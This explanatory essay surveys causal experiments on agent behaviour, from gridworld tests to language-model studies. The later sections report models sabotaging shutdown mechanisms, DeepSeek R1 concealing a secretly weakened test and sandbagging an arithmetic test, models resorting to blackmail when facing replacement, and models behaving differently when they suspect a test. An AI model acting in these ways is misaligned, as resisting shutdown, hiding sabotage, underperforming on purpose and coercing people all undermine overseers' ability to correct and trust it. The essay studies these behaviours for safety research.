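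The way the analyst withholds the key also matters. The released code withholds it by deleting it from the room before the run starts. To give an agent the key, the code also deletes it from the room, but adds it to an inventory that the agent can't see. When the door is open, these two situations look identical to the agent, so its success rate should be the same in both. B's published success rates don't fit this, at 99.3% with the key and 0.334 without it. If half the doors were open, 0.334 would mean that B got the pill in only two thirds of the open-door runs without a key. In the notebook, B's door is always closed, so B would never succeed without the key. The published figure must have come from a different set-up, perhaps one that withheld the key in another way. The discrepancy barely affects the result for B, because the formula multiplies 0.334 by the 0.2% or 0.4% of runs in which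 B leaves the key behind.

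## Applying the method to language models and what later research did

DeepMind's researchers had built the agents they tested, so they had a good idea which change would distinguish the possible explanations, but an analyst given an unfamiliar system lacks that knowledge. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* acknowledges that the analyst must think of the right hypothesis, and Déletang's team saw no clear way to automate the work. They nevertheless wrote that the method applies to language models such as GPT-3, which OpenAI had released the year before.

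### What takes the place of moving the reward

A language model writes text one piece at a time, drawing each at random from probabilities that depend on everything written so far. It becomes an agent when developers let it use tools, such as a command line or an email account. Its observations are its instructions (the prompt), the files it opens and the results its tools return. Its actions are the messages and commands it writes. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, in a passage called the chain of thought.

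Most of the manipulations used in gridworlds have a counterpart:

| In a gridworld | With a language model |
|---|---|
| Move the pill | Change the stated goal, or what achieves it |
| Change the floor | Change a detail in the prompt, a file or a tool result |
| Force the agent's next move | Write a sentence of reasoning or a command on the model's behalf |
| Rewind to a step and change the seed | Keep the text up to a chosen sentence and generate the rest again |

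Rewinding is simpler with language models, because the text so far is normally all that carries over from one step to the next. The analyst can restore an earlier state by resubmitting part of the transcript, but only if the provider lets outsiders resume a model in the middle of its reasoning. Aditya and Gerson worked mainly with open models in *Why Did My Model Do That?* because these allow more kinds of experiment than the interfaces of closed models.

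Fixing the random numbers helps less with language models than it did in the T-maze. Changing one word early in a prompt slightly alters the probabilities of everything after it, so two runs with the same seed can soon diverge. Researchers therefore run each version of a scenario many times and compare how often the behaviour occurs. They learn how often the model would act that way if the prompt were different, but not what would have happened in one particular run.

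### Why some models resisted shutdown

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism while working through a set of maths problems. The models might have been protecting themselves or just trying to finish the problems. Watching more runs would not distinguish these explanations, because shutting down halfway would also stop a model from finishing.

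In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined the question. In their experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro had to keep calling a command to get its next problem and submit all its answers at the end. On the third call, it received a warning that the next call would shut the machine down. They ran 1,000 episodes of each version and counted the model as compliant only if it made that next call immediately.

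| Version | Complied |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 7% |
| Prompt warns of a possible shutdown and tells the model to allow it | 84% |
| Prompt gives shutdown priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| Same priority, but shutdown also means wiping and replacing the model | 100% |
| Original instructions, with shutdown only after the model submits its answers | 100% |

The 7% figure makes the original behaviour look worse than it was, because a model that tried to submit its answers early or save them counted as non-compliant.

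The last row is the best evidence against self-preservation. A model that valued its own survival would have as much reason to resist after submitting its answers as before. The result with clear priorities is weaker evidence, since a model might prefer to keep running and still obey an unambiguous order. The clarified prompt also told the model to keep calling the command, because the model had sometimes responded to the shutdown message by making no call. Some of the rise from 84% to 100% may therefore come from telling the model how to comply. Even 1,000 successes in 1,000 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.4%.

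Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the model resisted because its instructions were ambiguous. A reader of the post objected that resisting shutdown to finish a task is what many safety researchers fear, since staying switched on is useful for almost any goal. On this view, the clearer prompt outweighed that reasoning without removing it. The experiment separates the task from survival as a motive, but it can't distinguish between these two explanations, because a model that was unsure which instruction took priority and a model that put the task first would both produce these results.

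Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced resistance to shutdown in OpenAI's reasoning models but often did not eliminate it. *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* describes a series of increasingly explicit prompts, ending with one that gives shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's wording. Palisade's *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, reports that models obeyed the shutdown instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

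These disagreements reveal a problem that gridworlds don't have. An intervention like "make the priority clear" can be worded in many ways with different effects, whereas "put the pill in the left arm" describes a single operation. An analyst who tests one wording has measured only the effect of that wording, and needs to test several before drawing conclusions about clarity in general.

### Several reasons for the same action

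Aditya and Gerson asked models to improve an email to investors. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client used its product to monitor an ethnic minority in Myanmar. In 65% of runs, the model Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle by adding its concerns to the email. It never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something mundane.

They then removed possible reasons one at a time. Removing the ethical content lowered the rate to 35%, a drop about three times as large as any other single change produced. Replacing Myanmar with Sweden lowered the rate only slightly, from 65% to 59%. But after they removed several other reasons, including signs that the company was misleading investors, the same replacement lowered the rate from 19% to 3%.

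This can happen whenever each of several reasons is enough alone, because removing one leaves the others in place. An analyst who tested only single changes would have concluded that the country hardly mattered. Testing every combination avoids this mistake, but the number of runs grows quickly. Six possible reasons give 64 versions of the scenario, which would take 6,400 runs at 100 per version.

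Kimi K2.5's disclosure rate also varied with the recipient. It disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board, 29% of those to a reporter and 11% of those to landlords. Aditya and Gerson inferred that the model was mainly protecting people who might lose money. That explanation fits the results for the board and the investors, but changing the recipient also changes the email's purpose and whether the news is relevant to it, so their inference about the motive is less certain than the measured rates.

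In another scenario, the model read a note saying that an earlier copy of itself had secretly made a test too easy, to prevent its use for weapons. DeepSeek R1 hid this from the testers in 46.9% of runs. When the note said a whistleblowing developer had done it instead, the rate fell to 7.4%, a much larger drop than in other models. Aditya and Gerson checked whether R1 trusted its earlier copy more, but R1 expressed doubts about the note in its reasoning at similar rates in both versions (12.2% and 16.6%). They concluded that R1 was trying to be consistent with itself. But the effect depended heavily on one line in which the earlier copy hoped the reader would understand, so R1's behaviour may reflect the note's persuasive wording as much as a settled disposition.

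An edit can also change more than the analyst intends. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Gerson and Aditya studied sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. R1 read that if it scored above 50% in arithmetic, developers would not deploy it and would make it unlearn skills. It scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs. In its reasoning, R1 often took a phrase about finding out whether it could be deployed as a hint that the user wanted a low score. Two sets of edits meant to remove that hint cut sandbagging to 6.5% and 4.2%.

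Gerson and Aditya concluded that R1 had misunderstood what the user wanted. But one set of edits labelled the threat as something models should ignore, and the other moved it to a list of changes at the bottom of a longer document. Both sets could have made the threat less prominent as well as clarifying the user's wishes, so a model that was protecting itself might also have stopped sandbagging. A better test would leave the threat where it was and add a plain request to score as high as possible.

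### Changing the reasoning instead of the prompt

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, intervened on the chain of thought. They used a scenario in which a model facing replacement learns of an executive's affair and may resort to blackmail. For each of four models, they took 20 runs that ended in blackmail and worked through the reasoning sentence by sentence. They kept everything before a sentence, generated the rest 100 times, and selected the continuations in which the new sentence meant something different. They then measured the importance of the original sentence Sᵢ as

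importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ P(outcome | sentence replaced) ‖ P(outcome | sentence kept) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Models often restate a deleted idea a few sentences later, so the researchers also computed a stricter version using only runs in which the idea never returned.

Sentences about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the stricter measure. With just two outcomes, initially equally likely, a divergence of 0.003 would mean a shift from 50% to about 54%. Sentences that planned the blackmail mattered more, but that is nearly true by definition, because a model that never writes down a blackmail plan will seldom carry one out.

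The low scores show that the written statements about self-preservation have little influence on the blackmail. Macar and colleagues took this as evidence that self-preservation does not drive the blackmail, but a model could be disposed to avoid replacement without writing about it, and deleting such a sentence would leave the disposition intact. Removing the threat of replacement from the prompt would test the motive more directly.

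The researchers also compared ways of inserting a thought, such as a doubt about the plan. Sentences written by hand or copied from other runs barely changed how often the model chose blackmail. Sentences the model itself had produced at that point in the reasoning had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A handwritten sentence may put the model in a situation it would never have reached alone. Pushing the floor-memory agent across its corridor raised the same concern. But sampling from the model can only test thoughts that the model was reasonably likely to have.

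A further experiment traced influence along a path, as the key-door experiment had. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B, answered multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. For 40 questions where the model had followed the hint, the researchers took reasoning that never mentioned it and pasted the first few sentences under the same question without the hint. The model gave the professor's answer more often as they pasted in more sentences, and the rise was usually gradual. Macar and colleagues concluded that the hint had biased many small steps. However, pasting in more of any argument for an answer should make that answer more likely, so the fair comparison is with reasoning from unhinted runs that ended in the same wrong answer.

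### When the model suspects a test

Unlike a gridworld agent, a language model has read about experiments and may behave differently if it concludes that it is in one. In the shutdown study, 33% of the non-compliant episodes under the original instructions contained reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. With the warning added, the share rose to 89%, but non-compliance became much rarer, so the number of non-compliant episodes with this reasoning fell from roughly 307 to 142 per 1,000 episodes overall.

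An edit can produce a false result by making a scenario look more like a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 40% of the runs it takes to be real and in none of those it takes to be tests. If it takes 10% of the original runs to be tests, it misbehaves in 36% overall. If a clumsy edit raises that share from 10% to 60%, the overall rate drops to 16%. The analyst would attribute the 20-point fall to whatever the edit was meant to change, although the model still misbehaves in 40% of the runs it takes to be real.

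Aditya and Gerson distinguished between a model that notices an artificial setting and one that works out what the test measures and adjusts to it. In the funding scenario, Kimi K2.5 behaved almost identically whether or not its reasoning mentioned a test. Fewer than 10% of runs mentioned one, and the researchers excluded those runs from their analysis. This is reassuring, but the researchers did not control which runs mentioned a test, so the comparison relies on observation, which the 2021 report warned against. It also cannot detect a suspicion that the model never writes down.

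Researchers can intervene on a model's suspicion that it is being tested by steering, or adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the network's internal activity while it runs. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in its Claude Sonnet model, where simple steering did better than more complex methods. An analyst could run every version of a scenario with and without steering and check whether editing the scenario has the same effect in both cases. Steering might change other things as well, so it would need controls too.

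### Whether to look inside the network

Steering already goes beyond the inputs and outputs that Déletang's team concentrated on. Some researchers think behaviour alone is too coarse. The Kempner Institute's ForageWorld is a 96×96 gridworld where agents search for food and water and avoid predators. Without any reward for exploring, agents learned to loop out from their starting point and back before settling into trips between known food patches. The researchers found this by analysing very long recordings of movement, but they considered it very difficult to tell from behaviour whether an agent was planning its route or deciding from moment to moment.

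The researchers trained a second network to predict the agent's position from its internal state, and it did so with high accuracy 50 to 100 steps ahead. They took this as a strong sign of planning, but it is only an association, because an agent that moves in regular ways might be predictable from its present position and direction even without a plan. A causal test would be to copy the internal state from a run in which the agent was heading for one patch into a run in which it was heading for another, and see whether it changed course.

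The 2021 framework already allows interventions on an agent's internal state, since its equations include the agent's memory as a variable and the released debugger can alter it. Déletang and colleagues deliberately chose high-level descriptions. "Follows the floor" doesn't specify how the network computes the rule, so it fits two networks that compute it differently until some situation makes them act differently. Looking inside the networks is most useful when it suggests what that situation might be.

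Even specialists in network internals now often begin by studying behaviour. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting and reading the chain of thought, and developing complex ones only after these fail. Aditya and Gerson used no methods that examine network internals.

### Finding hypotheses and automating the work

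The chain of thought often mentions a possible cause, which partly solves the problem of finding a hypothesis. *Model Incrimination* sets out a procedure in which investigators read the reasoning for ideas and then test them by changing the environment, so they do not have to trust what they read. When Kimi K2.5 had to justify its edits to the funding email, it cited investor protection in 100% of whistleblowing runs, the law in 97% and ethics in 84%, yet removing the ethical content had the largest effect.

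Researchers now also use language models for much of the work. The models classify thousands of transcripts as compliant or deceptive, and Google DeepMind has used them to search Gemini 3 Pro's training records for strange behaviour. People still chose the hypotheses and wrote the edits in the shutdown and funding-email studies. Aditya and Gerson recommend reading transcripts directly instead of relying on a model's summaries.

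The next step would be for AI agents to do the whole investigation. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers proposed investigator agents that would examine suspicious behaviour by running counterfactual experiments and inspecting the model's internals. The researchers expected these agents to be expensive, but cheaper than human investigators.

Automation would also make it easier to report false causes. If an agent tries 100 irrelevant edits and accepts any result that would arise by chance at most one time in twenty, it will report about five false causes. The agent would have to repeat each promising experiment on fresh runs before anyone acted on the result.

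### What the report influenced

The clearest direct use of the 2021 report is Google DeepMind's own Agent Debugger. Other researchers have run similar experiments, but they may have thought of them independently, since moving an object to see whether an agent follows it is a fairly obvious test.

The closest match appeared two months later, when Langosco, Koch and colleagues published *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents on the video game CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. They defined goal misgeneralisation as an agent keeping its abilities in a new setting but pursuing the wrong goal, which also describes the agent that followed the floor in the T-maze. The agents ignored the coin consistently across several training runs,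 but did so much less when it was placed at random in just 2% of training levels. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level.

Langosco and colleagues used these experiments to study how training produces such agents, whereas Déletang's team wanted to diagnose an agent that already exists. The experiments also have different origins. Langosco and colleagues credited one maze to an idea Evan Hubinger published in 2020 and another, with keys and chests, to a 2019 suggestion by Matthew Barnett, both of which came before the DeepMind report.

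Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, used interventions to decide what counts as an agent. They defined agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right and ends up on its chosen side with probability 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right gets the cheese with probability

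0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

A mouse that chooses left gets the cheese with probability 0.30. If someone changes the probability that the cheese is on the right from 0.9 to 0.1 and the mouse learns of it, left becomes the better choice, and a mouse that switches to left counts as an agent.

By this definition, most trained networks are not agents, because their weights no longer change and they can't adapt unless someone retrains them. Kenton and colleagues instead count the training process as the agent. Moving the pill in the T-maze tests a fixed policy, while comparing agents that learned in different mazes is closer to testing for agency as they define it, because it shows how the policy changes when the training environment does.

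In a comment on zac_kenton's forum post *Discovering Agents* (2022), Ryan Carey objected that the paper offers no complete procedure for identifying agents in a physical system, because someone first has to decide what counts as a policy. Tom Everitt, a co-author, agreed that the method relies on dividing up the variables in this way, but pointed to an appendix that shows how the division follows when the same situation repeats. In a separate exchange about computing requirements, Everitt wrote that the work was mainly valuable for clarifying concepts. Déletang's team had thanked Everitt in their report, so the two groups were in contact, but this does not show that one project led to the other. *Introduction to Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI* lists *Discovering Agents* and three other projects as examples of work by Everitt's group, but does not list the 2021 report.

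The language-model studies also drew on other work. Google DeepMind adapted its shutdown scenario from Palisade, Macar and colleagues built on earlier experiments that edited chains of thought, and Gerson and Aditya took their sandbagging test from the evaluation group Apollo Research. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran the shutdown study, co-wrote *Thought Branches* and advised Gerson and Aditya, so these studies' shared doubts about self-preservation do not come from independent groups.
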